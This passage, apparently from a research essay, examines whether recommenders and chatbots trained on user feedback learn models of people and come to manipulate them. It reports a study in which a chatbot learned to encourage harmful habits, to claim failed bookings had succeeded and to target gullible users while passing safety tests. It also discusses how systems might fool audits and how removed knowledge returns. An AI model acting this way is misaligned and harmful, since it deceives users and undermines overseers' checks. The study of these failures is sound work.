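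Kuaishou trains the recommender to predict the next video and, at the same time, to increase a reward. The reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which predicts how a user will respond to a video, including clicks, likes and watching. For 1% of users, the recommender generates 512 candidate videos, and training favours those the reward model scores above average. Each score concerns one video, so the reward doesn't include anything that happens afterwards. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*. They argue that reinforcement learning here aligns the recommender with its reward model and doesn't optimise long-term reward.

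The deployed version described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) uses recorded behaviour as the reward instead. It compares how long a user watched a video with how long the same user watched earlier videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter count as successes, videos the user marked as disliked count as failures, and training ignores the rest. In a week-long test on 5% of traffic, time spent in the app was 0.47% higher than with the first OneRec on the main service and 0.74% higher on a lighter version of the service.

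| | YouTube, 2018 | YouTube, 2019 | OneRec | OneRec-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Clicked videos, page, device and time | Features of user and item | Age, gender and viewing history | Profile and history, about 3,000 tokens |
| Network that summarises the user | Recurrent | Feedforward | Transformer encoder | Light processing, then a transformer decoder |
| Reward | User activity such as clicks and watch time | Engagement | Score from a reward model | Relative viewing time and dislikes |
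| Horizon | 4–10 hours | Several days, discounted by elapsed time | One video | One video |
| Training data | Logs, less than a day old | Pairs of successive homepage visits | Live stream, plus scored candidates | Live stream, including responses to its own choices |

The OneRec-V2 report acknowledges that fixed rules link short-term to long-term returns, and names direct optimisation of long-term value as future work. The system's current reward gives it little incentive to make people watch longer in general, because once a person's history reflects the longer viewing, the same viewing time ranks no higher than before.

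The engineers look further ahead when they compare versions, because one of their two main measures is how well the app retains users over seven days. If they keep whichever version retains users better, they are applying the slow, weak selection that *non myopia stories* describes, which could favour a version that shifts its users.

### Forecasting what a recommendation leads to

Long-horizon training is uncommon, judging by work at Pinterest, a site where people save and browse images. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that its authors knew of no reinforcement-learning method that aimed for long-term return visits at Pinterest's scale and also identified which recommendations led to those visits.

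Pinterest has since lengthened the horizon by other means. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, add up what a person does in the rest of the session after opening a recommended image, with later actions counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the credit for actions such as saving or downloading. Ranking models on the homepage, in search and in notifications use rewards of this kind. Of the deployed systems described here, this one comes closest to predicting what a recommendation leads to. But the network predicts only a total reward, which amounts to an action value learned by ordinary prediction. Two images could have the same total even if only one of them changed a person's tastes. Wang and colleagues' formal definition includes a model that predicts the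 whole sequence of later actions, but on the homepage and in search they rely mainly on predicting whether someone will open an image and go on to a valuable session.

Matveev and colleagues built a music recommender and trained it on a public dataset, but did not test it in a live service. Its policy learns from logs by REINFORCE, without a model. The reward is 1 for a like and 0.1 for listening to a whole track, with a discount factor of 0.9. A separate network learns to predict how users respond to tracks. When choosing a track, the system can use that network to simulate responses to several possible continuations, then play the track with the highest predicted return.

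A recommender that simulates users when it chooses tracks consults predictions about people, even though its policy is model-free. More simulation led to higher returns, but a model of users also estimated those returns, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the model's errors. The predictions may also reflect what users are like more than how tracks change them.

### What prediction losses add

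Engineers often train a recommender to predict something about users as well as to collect reward. In Ie and colleagues' network, the click prediction and the long-term value estimate share layers. Training on the click loss leads those layers to encode anything that helps predict the user's next response, whether or not the value estimate requires it. A network that minimised this loss would output the true probability of a click given the information it receives. Such a network would be a model of humans in the sense used so far, because it would predict what people will choose.

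A loss for predicting the next item doesn't always have this effect so directly. OneRec first learns to predict the videos that Kuaishou's older recommender showed, and according to its report, it couldn't do better than the older system with this training alone. Matveev and colleagues likewise start their policy as a copy of a network that predicts which track the previous recommender would play next. Both networks partly model another recommender, and they learn about people indirectly because that recommender chose items it predicted people would like. OneRec's later training discards the half of viewing sessions with the least watching, which moves its predictions closer to what people choose to watch.

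The YouTube network of 2018 is the closest of these systems to a purely model-free recommender. It has an extra output for estimating $\beta$, but Chen and colleagues blocked that output's gradient so it could not influence the summary of the user. Even so, the network's updates resemble those that train a network to predict the next clicked video, and would be identical to them if the ratio and $R_t$ were both 1. The policy therefore learns something like a forecast of clicks that gives more weight to clicks followed by more activity.

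Its candidates also went to a ranking model, and Ie and colleagues describe YouTube's ranker as optimising predicted clicks and engagement. A system can therefore have a model-free component and still contain a user model elsewhere. All the deployed systems described here include some prediction of how people will respond, either in the trained network or in another model that trains it or ranks its output.

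### Reading features out of the network

Researchers have recovered personal attributes from recommenders' output. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026), classifiers inferred the gender, age group and occupation of people in a film-rating dataset, with best accuracies of 76%, 47% and 21%. Random guessing would score about 14% on the seven age groups and 5% on the 21 occupations. The gender result is less impressive because about 72% of the people in the dataset are men.

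These classifiers take the recommendations as input, not the network's activations. *Gender In Gender Out* (2022) reports that earlier researchers inferred the same three attributes from recommendation lists together with user embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent users inside a recommender. Because the two sources were combined, the result doesn't show how much the embeddings contributed. Recovering age or gender from a system such as OneRec would also be little evidence of learning, since the network receives both as input.

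More detailed evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. A sparse autoencoder receives no labels, so researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on the sequences of films that people had rated, giving it only an identifier for each film. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the transformer's 64 activations at one layer using 2,048 features.

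The feature whose activity correlated most strongly with each genre had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single activations in the original layer. The correlation was highest for horror, at 0.71, and lowest for crime, at 0.29. Other features responded to Japanese animation, to the *Star Wars* films or to films from the 1980s. The network had learned these groupings from data on which users watched which films.

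Klenitskiy and colleagues also edited the features. They set one to a chosen value, converted the result back into activations and ran the rest of the network. For one user, whose list was mostly action films and thrillers, a high value for the science-fiction feature filled the list with science fiction, much of it also action or thriller. For another user, a negative value removed every science-fiction film. Across all test users, the share of a genre in the recommendations rose steadily with the value of its feature. Moderate changes usually reduced recommendation accuracy by less than 10%, while large ones reduced it more.

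The edits show that the network uses these features. Edits based on a supervised linear probe worked about equally well. Similarly, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, used a sparse autoencoder to find features related to an item's popularity, so that adjusting them would make a recommender favour popular items less.

It is less certain that the genre features describe a person's taste. Klenitskiy and colleagues compared each feature with the genre of the current film in the sequence, so a feature might indicate only that the person has just watched science fiction. To test for taste, researchers could check whether the feature stays active when a science-fiction fan watches a comedy.

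### Features that predict change

All these features describe what a person is like or what they have just watched. A feature for user dynamics would represent how a recommendation will change the person. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) states that deep networks trained to predict the next item implicitly learn how preferences change. They may, but good predictions alone do not show this.

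In the earlier example, half of all users are receptive to commentary and click it 40% of the time, while the others click it 10% of the time. Before any evidence, the chance of a click is 25%. After one click, a good predictor raises its forecast for the next commentary video to 34%, and after one skip it lowers it to 22%. The forecast changes even though the user has not, because the predictor has learned more about which group the user is probably in.

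A quarter of users click and three quarters skip, so the new forecasts still average 25%:

$$0.25 \times 0.34 + 0.75 \times 0.22 = 0.25$$

If seeing the video made people more receptive, the average response would rise. This suggests that a probe for user dynamics should look for information in the activations before a recommendation about how much showing an item will change the average response. The probe would also need the controls described for the simulated video site.

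No study seems to have run this kind of probe on a recommender trained for long-term reward. Klenitskiy and colleagues trained their networks only to predict the next item. Their data record what people watched or listened to but not what a system recommended, so the networks could not learn the separate effect of a recommendation.

A company would have better data. To collect more varied training data, Chen and colleagues showed 5% of YouTube's users recommendations chosen partly at random. With records like these, researchers could compare similar users who happened to see different videos, then test whether the network's summary of each user predicts how their later clicks differ.

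Pinterest has published a model that predicts change in users, but it is separate from its recommender. Wang and colleagues studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. A classifier predicted which users would do so from one day's behaviour, and scored 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

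Following chains of related images, and saving them, predicted the change in how often people visited. Light browsing across many topics also seemed to predict it, but the association became negative when Wang and colleagues compared each person's activity per image shown with that person's usual rate. Such reversals are a reason for caution when inferring causes from logs, because people who explore more deeply may already have been growing keener on the site. The classifier predicts how often people visit rather than what they will like, and Wang and colleagues used it only to choose which rewards to test.

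### Whether ranking changes people

Live experiments avoid that problem by assigning users to different recommenders at random. In Ie and colleagues' three-week test, people engaged more with YouTube when the ranker maximised long-term value than when it maximised immediate engagement. Wang and colleagues also report better retention in live tests. Both results show that ranking affects what people do while they use the recommender, but a better selection of videos would have the same effect on people whose tastes had not changed.

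Behaviour can also shift sharply for reasons unrelated to taste. When OneRec-V2 handled every request from a test group, comments on the main service rose by 29% compared with the first version, while views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45%. The group was getting different videos, which could explain both changes.

Levy's Facebook experiment is better evidence that a feed can change people, because it measured their attitudes towards the other political side. But the experiment changed which outlets people followed, not how an algorithm ranked posts.

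A test like Ie and colleagues' would come closer to answering the question if, after three weeks, YouTube gave both groups the same ranking and compared what they clicked. A difference that persisted would suggest that the long-term ranker had changed people in a way the myopic one had not. Myopic recommenders can also shift users, as one did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. A third group given random rankings would show how much the myopic ranker had changed its users.

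A lasting difference could still be a by-product. Ie and colleagues also ran a simulation in which watching a topic tends to increase a person's interest in it, and some topics have better videos. Their best far-sighted learner earned 9.7% more engagement than random recommendations, against 4.5% for the myopic ones, and it chose much better videos. Better videos also made sessions last longer, so the learner would have been rewarded for showing them even if users' interests never changed.

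Researchers could use the comparison in Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition of user tampering to distinguish a learned strategy from a by-product. The comparison requires removing the influence of recommendations on users, which is impossible with real people. It therefore needs simulated users, and researchers would first have to measure how real users change.

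## Language models trained on user feedback: a policy that begins with a model of people

The recommenders discussed so far had to learn about users from clicks, ratings and whatever their designers put in the input. A chatbot starts with much more, because its language model has already learned to predict text that people wrote, including conversations, and can often infer from a message what kind of person sent it. If training on user feedback then leads the chatbot to treat some users differently, the training may have taught it something new about those users, or only how to use what it had already learned.

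### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with eight billion parameters, to earn high ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The conversations were of four kinds:

| Conversation | Situation | Chatbot's turns | What the chatbot learned |
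|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | User feels drawn to a harmful habit | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, out of the user's sight | 2 | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | User is unsure whether to try something risky | 2 | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | User asks a question that reveals an opinion | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

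The researchers trained the chatbot with repeated rounds of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples rather than pairs of replies. In each round the chatbot held new conversations, and the researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth as good and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad. KTO then made the replies in the good conversations more probable and those in the bad ones less probable. This is model-free learning because no separate component predicts how a user will react.

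Llama had already been through safety training and behaved well at the start, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters learned them too. Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward such replies, so the experiment can't show how often real users would. They argue only that a minority plausibly would.

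They therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. "Gameable" users gave high ratings for encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot received notes on each user, and the notes on gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while still giving the others appropriate advice.

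An example with invented ratings shows why this requires information about the user. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while the others rate them 2 and 8. If 2% of users are gameable, encouraging everybody gets an average rating of 2.14, giving everybody sound advice gets 7.92, and fitting the reply to the user gets 8.02. A chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would therefore do best by giving them all sound advice. By contrast, the far-sighted recommender in the two-state example could hook every user without knowing anyone's state.

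### Remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training, but this made little difference to the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. It improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Those tests could also miss the targeting altogether. When 2% of the users in training were gameable, the chatbot scored the same as the original model, probably because the tests rarely contain the cues that set off its harmful replies.

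They also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to cast doubt on the trip instead. The filter was given the failed booking and instructed to look for hidden errors, but it still let many of these subtler replies through.

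### What selective treatment shows about the user's type

The network must detect some difference between users to treat them differently, but that difference need not be their susceptibility. In a follow-up experiment, the notes described users' color preferences instead of their gullibility. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. One user had a lucky red armband, for example, and another had a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gullible people.

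Liking red doesn't make a person easier to influence, so reward training must have created this association. The chatbot could have learned simply to encourage the habit when the notes mention red. A probe for user type would succeed on such a chatbot, but searching the notes for the word "red" would also identify the user type.

The difference in speed suggests that a model's existing knowledge of people can also slow its learning. Williams and colleagues propose that describing a user as gullible may make the chatbot more careful at first, so it takes longer to learn that encouragement earns high ratings.

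In another follow-up, gameable users and the others opened with identical messages, so they could be distinguished only by their later replies. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. Because half of the users were gameable, knowing whether a conversation was harmful provides about 0.23 bits of information about the user's type, out of a possible 1 bit. The activations that produced the chatbot's later replies must also have carried some of this information. They may have contained an estimate of how susceptible the user was, or only a record of how warmly the user had just responded.

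### What it leaves open about how users change

Gameable users in these experiments stay gameable, and the therapy conversations end after one reply. Nothing the chatbot does to such a user can raise a later rating, so this training doesn't reward it for learning how users change. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering" because the chatbot exploits how users already give ratings and doesn't alter what they want.

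In the advice conversations, a simulator estimates how likely the user is to take the risk after the chatbot's first reply. Users who take it have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to make users more likely to go ahead, but it could learn this without predicting their decision. KTO labels the conversation as a whole, so the first reply gets credit for the ratings that follow, much as commentary did in the video example. Exploratory runs with up to ten steps were unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than runs with one or two.

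Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasons before replying. In one case it wrote that it needed to validate a user's beliefs to keep him coming back. That is a prediction about the user's later behaviour, and reward training can't have taught it, because no rating depended on whether anyone came back. The prediction could have come from what the language model had already learned about people. But this is weak evidence that the chatbot uses such predictions, because it had not written out reasons during training, the prompt included repeated requests for deeper motives, and Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

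A revaluation test, which Williams and colleagues did not run, would be better evidence. A language model is easier to test this way than a Q-network because researchers can describe the change in words. They could tell the chatbot that users now rate it a week later, when those who gave in to a habit regret it. A chatbot that relies on cached responses would keep encouraging gameable users. The researchers should describe only the new consequence, since a chatbot could obey an instruction to stop without predicting anything.

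### Reading and editing a model's picture of its user

In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared these probes with classifiers that saw only short sequences of words or characters from the same conversations. The classifiers scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attributes, so Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy cannot show whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model.

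Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to change a language model's beliefs about the user as well as read them. Their data combined about 27,000 real conversations with about 31,000 adversarial prompts, which are written to get past a chatbot's safety training. The researchers began by asking the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, from gender and income to whether the user meant well. They treated the probabilities the model gave to the answers as its beliefs about the user, whether or not they were true.

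Two copies of the model then took part. One copy read the conversation, and a matrix $A$ compressed its activations $h$ into 128 numbers. The other copy saw only a question about the user, and a matrix $B$ added those numbers to its activations $h'$:

$$v = A h, \qquad h' \leftarrow h' + B v$$

Holmov and colleagues trained only $A$ and $B$, until the second copy gave the same answers as the model gave after reading the conversation. To change a belief, for example from low income to high, they averaged $v$ over each group and added the difference between the averages to the activations through $B$. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of answers to the intended one, compared with 21% for the same procedure on the original activations and 13% for random changes. The edits also changed answers about the other attributes 37% of the time on average, so they were not very precise.

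Since $B$ was trained to control answers to such questions, the 78% partly shows that the training worked. Changes in other behaviour are better evidence that the model uses these beliefs. When Holmov and colleagues edited only the belief about whether the user meant well, Llama refused the same requests at a substantially different rate. Editing the belief about gender affected the refusal rate about as little as random changes did.

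They also found that probes trained on artificial cues were poor at detecting the beliefs a model forms without such cues. Probes trained on prompts that stated or hinted at an attribute scored 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on the beliefs Llama formed from the main data. Probes trained on the main data scored 0.70 on those beliefs. Williams and colleagues' notes describe users' traits explicitly, so a probe trained on them might also fail with real users.

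A model's picture of its user includes what the user wants from the conversation. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked language models to describe the people behind requests for personal advice. The most frequent two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". The researchers trained linear probes to find directions in the activations that correspond to such assumptions, and moving the activations along these directions made replies less flattering. The direction for whether the user wants objectivity had the opposite effect to the one they expected, so a direction's name may not describe its effect.

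Cheng and colleagues also found that people expect more objective answers from an AI than from a person asked the same question. They suggest that language models flatter users partly because they learned from conversations between people. If so, a chatbot could begin reward training with a representation of its users that already favours flattery.

Language models may also have learned about particular individuals. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested 24 models and found that 22 reported less confidence that they would act as they had said they would when told that the user was a well-known Anthropic researcher rather than an unknown person. In larger experiments with two Claude models, the models' reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of the inspected trials. Most of the effects were small, and the study measured behaviour,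 not activations, but it suggests that a model can respond to who its user is without mentioning it.

The models in these studies were trained on more than text prediction. Developers usually also train chatbots on feedback from paid raters, as Williams and colleagues note. The studies therefore show that a chatbot can represent its user before developers train it on users' own ratings, but not that this representation came from text prediction alone.

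### Beliefs that do not determine the action

A language model may have information about a user and still not act on it. Two recent studies measured this gap between having information and acting on it in language-model agents, though they used puzzles rather than interactions with users.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid in which a key opens a door on the way to the goal. Probes read the agent's position, and whether it had the key and had opened the door, from its activations. This gave an estimated belief $q$ over possible states $s$. The researchers inferred from the agent's moves how much it valued each state, written $g$. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, the gap for the chosen action $a_t$ is

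$$R = \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a_t))\big]$$

Suppose the belief gives an 80% chance to a square where moving up is worth 1 more than moving left, and a 20% chance to one where moving left is worth 1 more. Moving up is then worth 0.6 more on average, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.6. The average gap was 0.47 when the agent had to move at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned in writing. Probes recovered its position less accurately after reasoning, so better information about its position doesn't seem to explain why it acted more consistently.

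These figures depend on rough estimates. Before reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 29% of moves in new states, compared with about 25% for guessing among four directions, so some of the gap may come from errors in the values rather than a failure to use information. The probes could also have read the agent's position from the input, since the prompt showed the whole grid. In the three clearest examples, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

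Okcu and colleagues then edited activations from which they could predict how settled the agent's choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. When they instead added a sentence to the written reasoning in favour of another move, the choice usually changed. They point out that this doesn't prove the agent makes no use of the information in those activations, because other edits might have worked.

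In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had agents write down which answers were still possible before each action, instead of using probes. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. The simulator uses the task's rules to calculate exactly which answers the evidence still allows. When the evidence was insufficient and their own lists still named several answers, untrained agents gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and task.

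Sin and colleagues then rewarded agents for gathering evidence while several answers remained possible and for answering when only one was left. The rate fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. The written lists did not become consistently more accurate, and the agents' answers were no more accurate than before at the same level of evidence. Their overall accuracy rose because they waited for sufficient evidence more often. The training mainly taught them to act on beliefs they could already state. However, a written belief may differ from what the activations contain, and a hidden object stays the same whatever the agent does, while a user might change.

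### Recruiting an existing model of people

Reward training on user feedback may work in a similar way. In most of Williams and colleagues' runs, each round collected 160 conversations per environment and labelled 20 of them. A few rounds provide very little data for learning to judge someone's character from a page of text. More plausibly, the chatbot could already recognise a gullible person, and the training taught it which reply such a person would rate highly. The colour experiment shows that training can attach a reply to almost any feature the model can already recognise.

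No one appears to have tested this directly. Researchers could apply a method like Holmov and colleagues' to the therapy chatbot before and after reward training, using natural conversations in which nothing states the user's type:

| What reward training did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Connected an existing estimate of susceptibility to the reply | Probe beats a text classifier, but editing the estimate doesn't produce encouragement | Editing the estimate produces encouragement |
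| Built a new estimate | Probe does no better than a text classifier | Probe does better, and editing the estimate produces encouragement |
| Attached the reply to particular wording | Either result is possible | Editing the estimate has little effect, but changing the wording does |

Researchers could make the same comparison for user dynamics, using a probe for how a reply will change the user and training that rewards the model for high ratings in later conversations.

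If reward training draws on existing knowledge, results from small recommenders may not carry over to recommenders built on language models. (Kuaishou's OneRec also uses a transformer, but it learns from viewing records.) In the two-state example, the myopic learner's table contained no information about how showing B would change a neutral user. A language model trained on the same immediate clicks could keep what it had learned from text about how people form habits, even though its reward never depended on that knowledge. If engineers later rewarded it for clicks over several months, it might only need to learn to use that knowledge, whereas the learner with the table would have to learn from experience that showing B leads to more clicks in the long run.

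## What the answers mean for keeping models of humans out of optimizers

A chatbot built on a language model starts out with the kind of knowledge of humans that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted researchers to be able to do without. In their 2019 essay, they asked for more work on advanced AI that performs well without models of humans, because almost all the practical research on safe designs was based on the assumption that a system would learn from human preferences or approval. They did not ask the field to abandon models of humans.

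### Why leaving people out might be safer

Their first argument is that models of humans can make audits less informative. Suppose engineers ask an advanced AI to design a city's transit system and then inspect the design. If the AI has learned what people approve of, its design may be partly suited to winning approval, so the inspectors' approval is weaker evidence that the trains will run well. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

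As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the designs a system might propose are good, and inspectors approve every good one. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, the probability that an approved design is good is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) = 0.91. If the system has learned what inspectors overlook, and they now approve 80% of the bad designs, the probability drops to 0.56.

Their second argument is that a bug in a system that has a lot of information about people could have worse results than the same bug in a system that has information only about puzzles. *Thoughts on Human Models* describes human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space". The essay adds that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

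Garrabrant later explained what he meant by "close" in a debate with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He said his main worry was that overseers who looked inside a system could not tell whether it was modeling people or manipulating them. He was less worried that a system that models people would spontaneously start to manipulate them. He thought overseers had a better chance of telling whether a system was modeling physics or people.

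### What exclusion would cost

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system without models of humans may be hard to put to good use. Someone would have to translate what people want into tasks that don't refer to people. Even then, the tasks could give the system information about people, because a transit system is for passengers and a puzzle reflects its designer's interests.

Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people supply the feedback. During the debate he accepted, as an exception, that a system learns more about people when they judge its reasoning as well as its results. He guessed that such feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but add only 1% in a marketing system, which has to model people anyway.

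Shah also doubted that keeping models of humans out would still work as systems became more capable. A much more intelligent physics system with goals of its own might seek resources, learn about people quickly and then deceive them. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on such systems forever. Shah preferred to improve human oversight, which requires systems to learn something about their overseers. He also wanted to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

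Recommendation resembles marketing, so it is a poor candidate for excluding models of humans. But researchers can use recommenders to test the proposal's assumption that a system is far from manipulating people if nobody has given it a model of them.

### If the policy only stores values

The two-state user and the user tampering experiment show that this assumption can fail. Both learners changed their users, although neither had a component that predicted how users would respond. If a network did the same, an inspector could search its activations for a prediction of how item B changes people, find none, and wrongly conclude that the network was harmless.

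Kumar and Garrabrant describe one way a system without a model of humans could come to fool people. If engineers keep rejecting designs that fail an audit and revising the system, the process favours systems whose flaws the audit misses. They consider this pressure weaker than that inside a system that models its auditors. A Q-learning recommender fits neither description. It has no separate model of humans, but each click or skip can adjust its policy, so the pressure to influence people operates throughout training.

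They also want the system's knowledge to have little mutual information with human preferences, which is a broader standard than having no user model. A table of values learned from clicks fails this standard because its entries summarise human responses. To meet it, designers would have to stop training on clicks, a much larger change than leaving out a user model.

A policy that relies on cached values is limited because it has to influence people and receive the reward before it can learn that the influence leads to reward. It could not work out in advance which lie a particular guard would believe, and Kumar and Garrabrant worry most about this kind of ability. Excluding models of humans could therefore still prevent manipulation that has to succeed the first time.

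It is less clear that cached exploitation stays within its training conditions. Suppose the two-state recommender has a third item, C, which neutral users click 30% of the time and which hooks them 25% of the time. The stored value of showing C to a neutral user is

$$0.3 + 0.9\,(0.25 \times 9 + 0.75 \times 7.73) = 7.54$$

The value for C is below the 7.73 for B but above the 7.45 for A. If the operator bans B for neutral users, the recommender immediately switches to C and keeps hooking people, but more slowly. It has only looked up the next-highest number, though an observer might think it had planned a way round the ban.

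Evans and Kasirzadeh's policy likewise applied its three phases to types of user it had not encountered before. Cached values make new forms of manipulation less likely, but they can make an old form harder to stop, because the learner may continue it after the reward is gone. When hooked users grew tired of B, the cached learner hooked about fifteen more people before it stopped, while a planner would have stopped at once.

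### If training builds the model anyway

The maze and cooking experiments suggest that a network can learn about hidden traits from reward alone when those traits affect it. A recommender built without a user model may therefore learn one anyway. This is better than the cached case because researchers can look for the model and try to remove it.

Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, tried this with gender. Their recommender compresses each person's history into a list of numbers, which it uses to choose films or music. They trained a second network to guess the person's gender from the list, while training the recommender to make the guess fail. They then froze the recommender and trained a new network, the attacker, to see what information remained.

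| Attacker's balanced accuracy (chance is 0.5) | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| After adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Recommendations became slightly less accurate, but so did those of an ordinary recommender trained for the same length of time. With strong enough adversarial training on the film data, the guessing network's accuracy fell nearly to chance, but new attackers still did better. Designers therefore need to test removal with a probe that was not used in the removal. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) extends the method to remove age and gender together.

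Susceptibility to influence would probably be harder to remove from a recommender than gender. It can often do well without encoding gender, but if identifying susceptible people gets it more clicks, each round of training rewards it for recovering that information.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested what happens when a concept is removed from a model but further training still requires it. They trained small language models to recognise names, then disabled the half of each model's neurons most associated with place names. In one model, the score for recognising names fell from 0.94 to 0.03. After two more passes through the training data, it was back to 0.92, and the concept had partly moved to earlier layers. In another model, disabling random neurons did more damage than disabling the chosen ones, so the damage wasn't always specific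 to the concept.

Erased information can return even when the new training data don't contain it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough that researchers can read what they have learned directly from the weights. Each network learned to detect several combinations of inputs. The researchers erased one combination, then trained the network for up to 60 passes on examples of the others only:

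| Method of erasure | Networks that recovered the erased combination |
|---|---|
| Training in reverse on the combination (gradient ascent) | 46% |
| Subtracting the weight changes that strengthen it | 83% |
| Training a new network to copy the old one, without examples of the combination | 0% |

The first two methods had barely changed the original weights, and later training moved them back along almost exactly the same path. Copying into a new network held up better against later training, but training on the erased combination itself restored it in every case. These networks have only two layers, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

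Larger models also relearn quickly. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrained a language model on paragraphs that were related to an erased concept but did not contain the test answers. The model's accuracy on questions about the concept had stopped rising by the second pass.

Keeping information out of a model from the start works better than removing it later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the text used for a model's initial training made it more than ten times as resistant to relearning as the best methods applied afterwards. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared removing individual medical words from the training data with using a leading erasure method. Restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much medical text after the words had been removed.

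In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and, after every 50 ordinary steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then had to train on 2.09 million tokens (words or parts of words) of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about 20 times as much text, but only about 0.01% of the amount used in the model's initial training.

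Keeping a model of humans out of a recommender trained on clicks is harder than keeping it out of any of these models. The relearning tests imitate an attacker who retrains a model on the forbidden subject, while a recommender's ordinary training continually supplies new human responses. Filtering could keep books on persuasion out of the training data for a recommender built on a language model, but it could not remove users' responses without also removing the reward. Any edit to such a system would need to be retested after each round of training.

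### If the policy consults the dynamics

A policy that predicts how its actions change people could use the same predictions for a new goal. If an operator asked it to raise purchases instead of clicks, it might work out whom to influence without first experimenting on them. This requires that the policy can receive a new goal. A language model can receive one as an instruction, but a recommender with a single built-in reward has no way to do so.

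The theorem by Richens and colleagues limits how far designers can keep models of humans out of optimizers. If an agent can reliably achieve many long goals that depend on changing people, and the theorem's other conditions hold, its policy must encode how those people change. But the theorem doesn't imply that a system that only designs proteins must learn about people, if it can achieve its goals without them. The theorem therefore supports Shah's claim that the task matters most.

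Richens and colleagues see a safety benefit in their result, because designers could extract the model from a capable agent's choices and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent improved. As in the revaluation test, a policy that uses its predictions can also respond to corrections without the retraining a cached policy would need. This makes it easier to redirect towards a good goal, but also more dangerous if its goal is bad.

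### Removing the incentive to change preferences

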